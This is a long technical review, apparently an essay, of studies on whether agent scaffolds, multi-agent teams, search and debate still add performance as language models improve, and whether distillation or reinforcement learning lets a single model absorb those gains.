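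For coding agents, *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop, as the unaided condition. It starts with public results on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent solved 52.80% of the issues, and OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold, solved 13.60 percentage points more. With Claude 4 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent solved 64.93%, and OpenHands' lead fell to 5.47 points. In log-odds, the lead fell from 0.57 to 0.25.

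They then ran their own experiment with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, comparing mini-SWE-agent with the product OpenCode. On 300 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, OpenCode's lead narrowed from 6.00 points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, to 2.67 points (eight tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. If the two scaffolds get different results on a fifth of the tasks, each lead has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance alone could produce a decline of this size. The trend is somewhat more believable because the lead narrowed gradually over the five Qwen models.

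The gain from OpenCode rose and then fell as DeepSeek models got stronger. It was small for DeepSeek-R1, larger for the intermediate models, and almost zero for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% without it. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a threshold effect, in which weak models cannot exploit a complex scaffold and strong models no longer need one.

The run records give this some support. In OpenCode, R1 averaged only 9 steps per task, while DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 75. But R1 also wrote about 2,300 tokens per step, compared with about 150 for DeepSeek-V3, so it may have been a different kind of model, not just a weaker one. R1 seems to have lacked the habit of working through many short tool calls.

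On more open-ended work, the stronger models gained more from OpenCode. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild a whole program from scratch while it experiments with a working copy. On a sample of 70 of these tasks, only the latest models benefited consistently from OpenCode. On the full set of 200, OpenCode added 8.80 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.34 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same two models had gained 2.67 and 0.6 points on software repair. The pattern was similar on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 varied jobs that use existing code repositories, where OpenCode began to help at Qwen3.6-Max in one model family and at DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other.

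Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to see where the ProgramBench gains came from. Subagents (helper agents with their own instructions) written for this kind of task raised the scores of the two strongest models by 5.91 and 4.46 points. Subagents for general software work lowered both scores. Automatic compression of the agent's history also lowered them, by 4.86 and 3.85 points, probably because it discarded details that the model needed later.

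The fuller scaffold also changed how much the agents explored. In one task, the agent with the minimal loop ran the working copy 133 times and its rebuilt program passed 25% of the tests, while the agent with the fuller scaffold ran the copy 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, the agent with the minimal loop ran the copy only three times before it began to write, while the one with the fuller scaffold ran it 45 times and did better. A later model could plausibly learn to judge how long to explore, but these experiments can't show whether that is happening because they cover only the strongest model in each family.

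### A rejected prediction

Starace pre-registered his study, publishing his predictions and methods before he collected data. He predicted that frontier models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold than mid-tier ones. He tested this on GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark with questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. He used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each question.

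No model answered in a single call. The nearest thing to an unaided condition was ReAct, a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. One of the other two scaffolds has a planner, an actor and a rater, who can send the work back. The other makes a written plan first and then carries it out. These are the Level 2 scores, leaving out runs that a particular software error had ended:

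| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute | Best minus worst, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

On Level 1, the gaps between best and worst were 25, 13 and 3 points for the three Claude models in the same order, 6 for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5.5. Starace rejected his prediction because Opus, the most capable Claude model, had the largest gap on the harder questions. In a statistical model of both levels that left out the same runs, most of the other models also gained less than Opus from the two structured scaffolds. That pattern did not hold when he counted those runs as failures.

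That rejection depends heavily on Opus. When the gaps are averaged within the groups the prediction named, the frontier models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) are less sensitive at both levels, with gaps of 17 points versus 24 on Level 2 and 4 versus 19 on Level 1. Broadly, sensitivity fell with capability on easy questions, but Opus was an exception on hard ones.

Opus's result is also the one that the study's faults affect most. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, all with Claude models. An error in handling failed web requests ended 314 runs, all in the two structured scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the Opus gap on Level 2 is 14 points instead of 28. The 28-point figure leaves them out, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. That is doubtful if the harder questions needed more web pages.

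The tools differed too. ReAct had a full web browser and no text editor, while the structured scaffolds had a search tool and an editor, so a gain over ReAct may come from the tools rather than from planning or rating. The two structured scaffolds had the same tools. On Level 2, the scaffold with a rater beat the simple plan by 26 points for Haiku but by less than 4 for Sonnet and Opus, a decline Starace had predicted. Gemini, however, did 11 points better with the simple plan.

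Finally, Starace had planned to run the models with reasoning modes on, but turned them off to control costs. A planner makes the model write out its approach before it acts, and a reasoning mode does much the same within a single call. Opus might therefore have gained some of the 28 points without a planner if its reasoning mode had been on.

### Why the results differ

Task difficulty accounts for part of the disagreement. With the rater scaffold, Opus scored 2 points lower than with ReAct on Level 1 of GAIA and 28 points higher on Level 2, and the strongest models Hu and colleagues tested gained most on the most open-ended work. But scaffolds can help by very different amounts on tasks of similar difficulty. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Gemini-2.0-Flash on its own solved 25.0% of the AIME problems and 22.3% of BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks. Using a team of agents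 raised the first score by 13.3 points and the second by 0.7.

The structure of a task seems to matter more. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs, using nine models and six benchmarks. The single agent already ran in a loop with tools, and both sides had the same tools and the same maximum number of iterations. On financial analysis, the single agent averaged 34.9%, and a team with a central coordinator raised that to 63.1%. On command-line tasks, the single agent had a similar score (34.4%), but the same team design lowered it to 27.8%.

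The financial questions split into parts, such as news, company filings and operations, that agents can research in parallel. All four multi-agent designs lowered the score on the Minecraft benchmark, where crafting an item doesn't split up this way. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns, whereas the team used messages to divide up largely unnecessary work.

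Saturation explains some of the shrinking gaps. Opus scored 83% on GAIA Level 1 with ReAct, and Gemini-2.0-Flash solved about 94% of GSM8K alone, so neither had much room to improve. But saturation can't explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap on SWE-bench Pro nearly vanished while two-thirds of the issues remained unsolved. OpenCode repaired a net 1% of that model's failures. Perhaps the failures that remain after a model improves are ones a scaffold can't fix either. Hu and colleagues suggest that recent models may already have learned the workflow the scaffold supplies, because developers have trained them heavily on this type of task.

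Model family also matters, though family alone explains little. On GAIA Level 2, the scaffold with a rater added 19 to 28 points for the Claude models but at most 6 for Gemini and GPT-5.5. The Claude models also had low ReAct scores, perhaps because they were worse at using ReAct's browser. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B did best on college physics with two agents and Llama-3.1-70B with four. Qwen also scored much higher, at 86% against 61%, so capability could explain the difference as well as family could. Gains were more consistent across families on Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, where the coordinated team gained between 32 and 46 points with the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

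### Is there a capability threshold?

Under the threshold explanation, models below a certain capability can't use the scaffold, and models above a higher level no longer benefit from it. The gap should then grow and later shrink as models get stronger, and on harder tasks the peak should come at stronger models. This would reconcile most of Hu and colleagues' results. Many of their models are past the peak on software repair, but even the best may still be approaching it on ProgramBench.

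Fairly good evidence supports the lower limit. Toolformer's smallest models gained nothing from a calculator. On GAIA Level 2, Haiku scored 7 points lower with a written plan than with ReAct, while Sonnet and Opus scored 19 and 27 points higher. The limit depends on the scaffold, since Haiku gained 19 points from the version with a rater.

Kim and colleagues proposed a specific upper limit. They estimated that adding agents stops paying once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The formula for the gap shows why such a limit might exist, and why it is unlikely to be the same everywhere. The gap falls to zero when

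*u* = *r* / (*r* + *h*)

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the same condition for one round of debate, assuming that *r* and *h* stay constant. A limit of 45% means that the team repairs a failure about 0.8 times as often as it spoils a success. If it did so twice as often, the limit would be 67%. Both rates depend on the task, the scaffold and the model, so it would be something of a coincidence if one percentage held across all of them.

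Kim and colleagues' data are not very strong evidence for a universal limit either. Adding the single agent's score to their statistical model did not improve its predictions of held-out results (the share of variance explained went from 0.363 to 0.358). Also allowing that score and other factors to interact raised the share only to 0.373.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service, using six models to compare a single agent that had tools with a team of three agents. In the two clearest cases where the single agent scored below 45%, the rule predicted that the team would help, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. This was partly due to the team's design. Its planner could not see the definitions of the tools that another agent used, and that agent made only a quarter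 of the planner's record changes exactly as ordered. The result is therefore evidence against applying the rule to every team, but weaker evidence against applying it to well-designed ones.

Yang and Shi also show how a threshold can appear where none exists. Suppose a single agent happens to get a lucky score. The measured gain then looks small, because the gain is the team's score minus that lucky score. If a share λ of the variation in single-agent scores is real and the rest is noise, a true slope of β appears as

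λβ − (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.8 and no true relation, the gain seems to fall by 0.2 points for each additional point of single-agent success. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's capability on the other two kinds of conversation. Their estimated slope was −0.41, but the interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68, so the gain might decline steeply with capability or even increase.

The gain from using a team doesn't always peak at a stronger model when the task is harder, although the threshold explanation predicts that it will. *MedMASLab* (2026) tested four sizes of one Qwen family on medical questions, comparing teams with a single agent. Teams gained most at 32 billion parameters on MedQA, which resembles a licensing exam, but at 7 billion on MedXpertQA-MM, a harder, expert-level test with images. The threshold explanation fits many of the observed trends, but it could fit almost any trend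 unless someone says in advance where the peak will be.

### From a range of models to the next model

The studies agree more when the target is fixed at a weaker model's aided score. Gemini-2.0-Flash alone beat the ChatGPT teams on all three of Gao and colleagues' tests in the table. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Opus scored 67.6% with mini-SWE-agent, just above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 66.4% with OpenHands. On GAIA Level 2, Sonnet with ReAct narrowly beat Haiku with its best scaffold.

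There are exceptions even here. Opus with ReAct scored 19 points below Sonnet with its best scaffold, though GPT-5.5 with ReAct scored above Sonnet. GPT-3, which had no tools but was about 25 times as large as the biggest Toolformer model, beat Toolformer on three sets of general knowledge questions where Toolformer relied on Wikipedia search. But on the math problems in ASDiv, where Toolformer had a calculator, GPT-3 scored 14.0% against Toolformer's 40.4%. Scale made up for the lack of search sooner than for the lack of a calculator, at least when the model had to answer almost at once.

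Such comparisons can show that a stronger model without aid can beat an older model's aided score on a particular benchmark. They don't show when this will happen, or that the stronger model learned what the scaffold did, since it may solve the tasks in a different way.

Extrapolating the moving target is harder, because differences among current models are a poor guide to how future models will differ. Haiku 4.5 is a small recent model, and its developers could use training methods that did not exist when large models of similar ability were new. Comparing it with Opus shows what a larger, more expensive model can do with today's methods, but not what next year's training will add, including deliberate training on the behaviour that scaffolds now produce. The successive releases that Hu and colleagues studied are closer to a historical sequence, but training methods and developers' attention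 to software repair changed along with general capability.

The number of runs can also make the results seem more precise than they are. Starace planned 6,255 runs, which is plenty for measuring five models on two sets of questions. But a trend across models has only five data points, three of them from one company. One unusual model can reverse the conclusion, as Opus did.

These studies also hold the scaffolds fixed, while developers will build new ones for stronger models. Extrapolating in a straight line from small models can also miss a gap that appears at larger sizes. Toolformer's 124- and 355-million-parameter models gained almost nothing from a calculator, but slightly larger models gained a lot.

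## Can a model be trained to reproduce its own scaffold?

Distillation tests internalization more directly than comparing weaker and stronger models, because the student learns from the scaffold's own runs. If a student of the same size reaches the scaffolded score without the scaffold, a model of that size can evidently absorb the gain. If it falls short, the student may be unable to carry out the computation, or the training may have taught it poorly. Most of the disagreement over the results is about which explanation is right.

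### Copying the record of a search

Gai and colleagues began with two tasks small enough that they could train every model from scratch. In one, the model writes a string of 64 brackets of four types and must close every opening bracket with a matching one in the right order. The other is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target. Their version used a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. Each task had a familiar test set, which resembled the training data, and a shifted one, which had different bracket frequencies in the first task and longer solutions in Sokoban.

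The base model was a two-layer network with about 680,000 parameters, trained on correct solutions. Gai and colleagues put it inside two search scaffolds. In the first, a backtracking procedure called VGB, the model proposes a step and a verifier estimates the chance that the model will finish correctly from there. If the step changes that chance from *V* to *V′*, the scaffold retracts the step with probability 1 − *V′*/*V* or a small minimum probability, whichever is larger. It therefore retracts about half of the steps that halve the chance of success. The second scaffold, A* search, keeps a list of board positions and always expands the one with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated moves remaining. It expands a position by trying only the two moves that the base model rates most likely.

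The traces were written logs of these searches. A VGB trace gives the verifier's score before each decision, so it shows what prompted every retraction. An A* trace lists each position the search opened or closed and ends with a plan. The student had the same size and architecture as the base model and had to write such a log without a verifier. The unaided condition was therefore a single call with a long chain of thought.

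Students trained only on traces did worse than the base model. Students that began as copies of the base model and learned from a mix of traces and ordinary solutions performed close to the base model and well below the scaffold. Gai and colleagues then checked whether better training would help. They varied the share of ordinary solutions from 0% to 100%, the length of training from 3,000 to 8,000 steps, the number of traces from 1,000 to 20,000, and the mix of puzzles behind the traces. They also tried four trace formats for VGB and several random seeds for the students trained from scratch. With VGB, raising the share of ordinary solutions to 30% repaired the damage from training on traces alone, but raising it further did not lift the student above the base model. Using 20 times as many traces barely changed the result.

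### Three changes that narrowed the gap

Making the student larger helped most clearly. On Sokoban, the largest students of VGB, with up to eight times the base model's parameters, passed the scaffold's score on both test sets. The A* students improved steadily too, and their shortfall dropped from 65 points to 13 as they grew, but even a student 17 times the size of the base model did not catch up. (The A* scaffold set a high bar, since it solved 99% of the familiar puzzles.)

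A simpler scaffold was easier to learn. Gai and colleagues replaced VGB on the bracket task with a rule that deletes the last four brackets whenever a verifier flags an error, then lets the model try again. They count the same-size student as matching this scaffold on familiar strings. When the scaffold had a perfect verifier, the best student only partly matched it, scoring 97.0% compared with 99.6% for the scaffold and 94.7% for the base model. On shifted strings, the same student scored 67.7%, slightly above the base model's 65.0% but far below the scaffold's 87.3%. The student also had help from software, which deleted the last four brackets each time the student wrote a special backtracking token. Without that help, it scored 47.0% on shifted strings, well below the base model, so training had made its unaided output worse.

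The third change was a longer chain of thought. With it, a small model matched a scaffold on modular arithmetic once it wrote out nearly every step. Gai and colleagues conclude that students fall short because they lack the capacity to represent the whole search. They prove a version of this for students that use a short chain of thought to find paths in graphs.

### A branching scaffold for mathematics

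They then used a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with its built-in thinking mode turned off. Their scaffold calls the model in a tree. Each call at the bottom attempts a competition problem independently, and each call above reads several solutions and writes a new one. With four branches at each of three levels, the tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls. The scaffold doesn't use a verifier.

They kept the runs with a correct final answer, flattened each into one text, and fine-tuned the same model to write the whole text in a single call. On 500 other problems, the model alone solved about 31%, the 85-call scaffold solved 43.6%, and the fine-tuned "students" levelled off near 36%, recovering about two-fifths of the scaffold's gain. With small trees, the student recovered most of the gain. Larger trees kept improving the scaffold but not the student, whose accuracy collapsed with three-level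 trees.

Training more of the student's parameters added at most about 2 points. Replacing the student with Qwen3-4B raised performance above the scaffold's, which Gai and colleagues interpret as further evidence that capacity was the limit.

However, a 4-billion-parameter model is better at mathematics than a smaller one even before it is trained on traces, and Gai and colleagues report no score for an untrained 4B model. *MAS-OPD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a scaffold in which two agents answer separately and revise when they disagree. An untrained Qwen3-4B, called once without the scaffold, beat Qwen3-1.7B with it on five of six coding and mathematics benchmarks, scoring 47.2% against 23.2% on the olympiad problems. Gai and colleagues used a different scaffold, so these numbers don't carry over, but their 4B student may have succeeded mostly because of its size.

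### From a size sweep to a forecast

A sweep of this kind gives a scale equivalent fairly directly. A forecaster plots the students' log-odds against the logarithm of their size and finds the size at which the curve crosses the scaffold's score. On Sokoban, with the same base model and puzzles, the student needs at most 8 times the parameters of the model inside the scaffold to match VGB, but more than 17 times to match A*. Forecasters therefore can't apply one scaffold's equivalent to another, even on the same task.

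The mathematics experiment tested only two model sizes, so the equivalent parameter multiple can only be placed above 1 and at or below 4/1.7 ≈ 2.4. With data increased in proportion, 2.4 times the parameters means about 5.5 times the training compute. If effective training compute for models of this class quadruples every year, the forecast is that a single call will match the old 85-call score within ln 5.5 / ln 4 ≈ 1.2 years, or about 15 months.

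This forecast applies only to a fixed target. The missing control matters little there, because the forecast is the same whether the larger model succeeds by copying the scaffold or by being better anyway. The forecast doesn't extend to the moving target, because a 4B model in its own branching scaffold might again score well above a 4B model alone.

Even for the fixed target, one sweep is weak evidence about frontier models. It is unclear whether Gai and colleagues matched the 4B student against the 85-call tree or the four-call tree they used for many of their training variations, and the smaller tree would be an easier target. They turned off thinking mode, whereas frontier models reason at length before answering, and a longer chain of thought was one of the changes that had closed the gap elsewhere. The experiment used only two small models, so it does not show that the equivalent stays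 near 2 when the model inside the scaffold is hundreds of times larger.

Gai and colleagues got a different result when they tested a stronger model, QED-Nano. This 4-billion-parameter model for writing olympiad proofs was trained on the solutions of a 685-billion-parameter model and then by reinforcement learning. Trees of five to seven calls gave it no clear gain over a single call. A 40-call tree did, but its full trace was about 1.4 million tokens long, over five times the model's context window, so nobody could train a student model to write it out. The test problems came from the set used in QED-Nano's reinforcement learning, so small scaffolds may have helped less than they would on new problems. On a separate set of olympiad proofs, the scaffold built by QED-Nano's developers raises its score from 40.0% to 56.9% and uses about 22 times as many tokens.

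A student model could learn to reach the same answers while writing less than its scaffold did, but training on complete traces doesn't encourage this.

### Distilling a debate

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, distilled debates instead of searches. Five copies of a model debated each problem for up to three rounds. The researchers then used the solutions that reached the right answer to train single models, which answer in one call with a chain of thought. They tried copying the solutions directly, copying a selection chosen for variety, and reinforcement learning with rewards from a separate model trained to score individual reasoning steps.

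The reported average improvement is 4.8%, slightly less than the debate itself achieved. In most of the experiments, though, the debaters were larger than the student, so the student could gain from imitating a better model whether or not it learned anything about debating. The biggest improvements fit that explanation. Gemma-7B went from 51.1% to 66.3% on the GSM8K word problems after learning from debates among copies of Qwen3-32B, a larger model from a different family.

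The tables also include the most relevant case here, Qwen3-8B trained on debates among copies of itself. It scored 88.2% on GSM8K alone before training. After training on debates about GSM8K problems, it scored 87.1% with plain copying, 86.4% with the varied selection and 88.4% with step scores, none of which is a meaningful gain. With 32B debaters, the step-score method raised its score to 89.1%, but that is still only about one standard error above the starting score on a test of roughly 1,300 problems, and the paper reports no error bars. GSM8K leaves an 8B model little room to improve, so these results are weak evidence that debate can't be internalized, and they provide no evidence that it can.

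Luo, Jin and colleagues also increased the number of debaters from 5 to 10 and 20, keeping Qwen3-32B as the debating model. The 8B student improved slightly with each increase, but the 0.6B student gained nothing beyond five debaters and sometimes got worse. The researchers attribute this to the smaller model's limited capacity, since more debaters produce longer and more varied reasoning. The result agrees with what Gai and colleagues saw as their trees grew, although the differences are small enough that a few repeated runs might change it.

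Student models trained on a scaffold's records commonly recover part of its performance. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) reports that an 8B student trained on filtered traces from a larger teacher recovered about half of the teacher's single-attempt ability on unfamiliar tasks.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

These shortfalls may reflect how the student was trained rather than limits of its capacity. A student trained on fixed traces sees only situations that its teacher got into. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it faces a situation the traces don't cover, and further mistakes become more likely. On-policy training avoids this by letting the student make its own attempts and having a teacher correct or score them.

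Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, put the difference in terms of error bounds. For a task of *H* steps and an error rate of ε per step, the expected number of extra errors is at most

copying fixed traces: ε*H*(*H* − 1)/2  
correcting the student's own attempts: ε*H*

With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bounds are 1.9 errors and 0.2. (These are worst cases. The two error rates are also measured in different situations, the teacher's in the first line and the student's in the second.)

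One experiment trained a 7B model with a 72B teacher. Both ran in a plain agent loop with a code interpreter and a search engine, so the aim was to make up for the student's smaller size, not to remove a scaffold. When the student copied the teacher's traces, it averaged 43.0% on eight mathematics and factual benchmarks. When it made its own attempts and the teacher corrected only the earliest error in each, it averaged 46.1% from the same number of training tasks. Reinforcement learning that started just before those errors raised the average to 52.3%, slightly above the teacher's 51.1%. Reinforcement learning after copying alone reached 48.2%. Copying the teacher's traces therefore left the student well below the scores it could reach, and reinforcement learning raised them more than the corrections did.

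*Harness-Zero* applied the idea to train a student model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work without its scaffold. Without the scaffold, the student ran in a minimal agent loop with only a command line. The scaffold added specialised tools, rules that block risky actions, written instructions and stored experience for each of three kinds of work. During training, a second model read the scaffold's guidance and corrected the student's proposed actions before the loop carried them out. Before training, the student averaged 23.3% without the scaffold and 41.7% with it. After training, it averaged 44.3% without the scaffold.

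The correcting model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is far stronger than the student, so the obvious worry is that the student simply learned from GPT-5.6 Sol. A set of controls on one of the three tasks, predicting which chemicals react to form a given product, speaks to this. Each student trained on runs from the same 500 tasks:

| What the student trained on | Score alone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% |
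| GPT-5.6 Sol's runs without the scaffold | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the scaffold | 3% |
| The student's own runs in the scaffold | 12% |
| Its own attempts, corrected without the scaffold's guidance | 11% |
| Its own attempts, corrected by a model that knew the answer | 15% |
| Its own attempts, corrected with the scaffold's guidance | 30% |

The design in the fourth row is close to that of Gai and colleagues, and it also failed. The last row shows that the same student could learn much more. Corrections from GPT-5.6 Sol without the scaffold's guidance achieved nothing, so the guidance must have contributed, though a weaker corrector might not have been able to apply it. The 3% result occurred because the student had learned to call tools that were no longer available, and in many runs it used up its turns trying to call them.

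The student mostly learned procedure, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it and reloading it after saving. On spreadsheets and a set of simulated phone and office applications, it did better alone than the untrained model had done with the scaffold. On the chemistry task it scored 30%, below the untrained model's 38% with the scaffold, because that scaffold also supplied chemical knowledge and code for checking answers. These are single runs on 100 tasks or fewer, so the student's overall lead of 44.3% to 41.7% could easily be noise, but its rise from 23.3% before training is much too large to be.

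*Training with Harnesses* trained Qwen3-8B using a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher, rather than a stronger model. Qwen3-8B answered without the scaffold, and the copy, which could see the scaffold's output, scored each token of the answer. On predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, Qwen3-8B initially scored 55.3 without the scaffold and 60.2 with it, on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall. After training, it scored 69.5 without the scaffold, and reattaching the scaffold lowered the score to 68.4.

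Here the extra help came from the data, because the scaffold in training used labelled cases and the one for mathematics had access to the reference solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same labelled cases reached 62.4, also above the scaffold. On a second task, classifying chemical reactions, it reached 90.0%, compared with 90.8% for the on-policy method. For mathematics, the paper reports the scaffold's result on one attempt and the trained student's best of eight, so the two can't be compared.

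The student also picked up the habit of arguing from precedent. The scaffold had worked by retrieving similar cases. By the end of training, the student cited a specific past case in 97.5% of a sample of its answers on criminal charges, even though it was given none. The measurement doesn't show whether the cited cases were real.

Gai and colleagues chose plain copying because they argue it is provably the best method when capacity is not a constraint, which would make its failures a reasonable measure of capacity. The chemistry controls undercut that argument, since copying failed completely even though the student had more than enough capacity. But the methods that succeeded all had either a much stronger corrector or the right answers, and their scaffolds were mostly short routines rather than deep searches. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would train Qwen3-1.7B on its own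 attempts with the branching scaffold as its only teacher.

### Turning many attempts into one

Repeated sampling is a scaffold with no strategy for the model to copy, because the attempts are independent. A model internalizes it by learning to succeed on the first attempt. Researchers measure the performance of repeated sampling with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. This is equivalent to the score of a scaffold that samples *k* times and has a perfect judge. Pass@1 is the model's unaided score, which here means one call with a chain of thought.

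Reinforcement learning should convert pass@*k* into pass@1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) concluded that current methods do little more than that. The base model already produced the lines of reasoning that the trained models used, and the range of problems a model could solve at all often narrowed as training went on. Six popular algorithms performed about equally, and all fell well short of reliably solving every problem the base model could sometimes solve. Distillation from a stronger teacher did add new patterns of reasoning.

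If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, a forecaster can use the base model's pass@*k* at large *k* as a ceiling on what the trained model will do in one attempt. The problems the base model solves occasionally would then be the candidates for absorption.

Later work has found that the ceiling holds in some cases but not others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and states flatly that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) tested a 1.5B mathematics model before and after training with a standard algorithm. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27B model to translate descriptions of programs into conditions a computer can check.

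| Study | Attempts per problem | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why* | 64 | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| *Flat-RLVR*, average of five test sets | 256 | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| *AuXSpec* | 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |

The first decline, from 66.7% to 63.3%, could come from a single problem, because a model would get those scores by solving 20 and then 19 problems out of 30. In *Flat-RLVR*, the trained model newly solved 5.4% of the problems and lost 6.3%, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. The gain in *AuXSpec* is much clearer, because 33 problems were solvable only after the training and one only before it. Even with 256 attempts, the untrained model scored below the 88.2% that the trained model reached with eight.

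One possible reason for the contrast is that some tests are easier to pass by luck. Three of the five sets in *Flat-RLVR* come from the AIME competition, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would hit the answer at least once in 256 tries on about 23% of problems (1 − 0.999²⁵⁶). Pass@256 may therefore overstate a base model's abilities, and a trained model that guesses less would appear to have lost some. A formal condition for a program is harder to guess. Another possibility, which *AuXSpec* takes from Liu and colleagues (2025), is that long training expands a model's range most where the model starts out weak.

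Losses at large *k* can also be real. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a change in how often a model uses each of several strategies across all problems. Suppose a model uses strategy A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, where A solves nine of ten problems and B solves only the tenth. Its pass@1 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, and in 16 attempts it solves practically everything. If training raises the use of A to 95%, pass@1 rises to 86%. But the model now solves the tenth problem within 16 attempts only 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56% of the time, so pass@16 drops to about 96%. The paper proves that once strategies are specialised in this way, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. Whether the base model overtakes the trained one at large *k* depends on whether the losses fall on the hardest problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*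 (2026) likewise says the risk lies in problems the base model rarely solves, since it has little to lose on those it never solves.

Problems that the model almost never solves give it little reward to learn from. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of including at least one success. If it solves a problem 0.01% of the time, only about one group in 600 includes a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason standard training stalls at the limit of a model's ability, and argues that a curriculum, or planned progression of training problems, can extend that limit. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar with tasks that their student had failed even after several corrections by the teacher. After reinforcement learning, the student solved about a quarter of a held-out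 set of such tasks. They had selected tasks the student had failed, so retrying alone would have solved some of them, but most of the newly solved cases they inspected showed a better strategy, such as an added check before answering.

These results make the sampling gap harder to use as a measure of internalization. In *What Broke & Why*, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell by 3.4, so the gap between them shrank by 5.5 points. The model absorbed only the 2.1 points. The other 3.4 were lost coverage, unless they were due to chance. The Nemotron model's gap on olympiad programming widened after training that was mostly distillation from a stronger model, the one method that Yue and colleagues found to broaden a model's range. To predict the sampling gap, a forecaster therefore needs to know how the next model will be trained, and should track both scores separately.

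## How many sequential steps does a task require?

Models trained on their own scaffold's traces often performed worse than the scaffold, and it was hard to tell whether they had learned badly or could not carry out enough sequential steps. Knowing how many steps a task requires would answer this question in some cases before any training.

Serial depth is the smallest number of steps in a computation that must happen one after another, however much is done in parallel. Suppose you have to add 1,024 numbers. Keeping a running total takes 1,023 additions in a row. With enough helpers, you could add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. The helpers would still do 1,023 additions in total. No other arrangement of two-number additions is faster, because each round can at most double how many of the original numbers a result includes. The serial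 depth is therefore 10.

### Drawing a task's dependency graph

You can estimate the depth of a less tidy task by diagramming one method for doing it, with a dot for each step and an arrow from one step to another wherever the second needs the first one's result. The number of dots on the longest path along the arrows is the number of steps the method has to take one after another. The expression (3 + 4) × (2 + 5) has three operations, but its longest path has only two, because the additions don't depend on each other.

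A scaffold can also be drawn as a graph, with model calls as the dots. The largest branching scaffold that Gai and colleagues distilled made 85 calls, but its longest path was four calls. Two hundred independent attempts have a longest path of one call, plus whatever selects the answer. GenCorrect, the programming-contest scaffold, has a path of at least five calls, because each of its five rounds uses the judges' scores from the round before. Much of what these scaffolds add is therefore parallel work. A model in a single call writes one token after another, so to copy the 85-call tree literally, it would have to do in sequence the work that the scaffold could do in parallel.

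The longest path in a graph of the steps depends on the method, so it gives only an upper bound on the task's depth. For example, adding 1,024 numbers with a running total gives a longest path of 1,023 steps, but adding them in pairs takes only 10 rounds.

The shortcut can be harder to spot. Suppose one-way streets link 128 junctions, and you want to know whether you can drive from one junction to another. A natural search lists the junctions one street away, then those two streets away, and so on, which can take 127 rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses path doubling, which needs only seven. The method starts by recording every pair of junctions that a single street connects. The first round then checks, for each pair of junctions, whether some midpoint joins two recorded paths, which finds all paths of up to two streets. The next round finds paths of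 up to four streets, then eight, and so on. Each round checks every combination of start, midpoint and end, which is about 2.1 million combinations.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. Five of these classes matter here. The first two are defined by circuits in which a gate can take any number of inputs and the number of gates grows at most polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

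| Class | Problems solvable with |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus gates that take a majority vote, which lets the circuit count |
| L | working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, enough for a few bookmarks |
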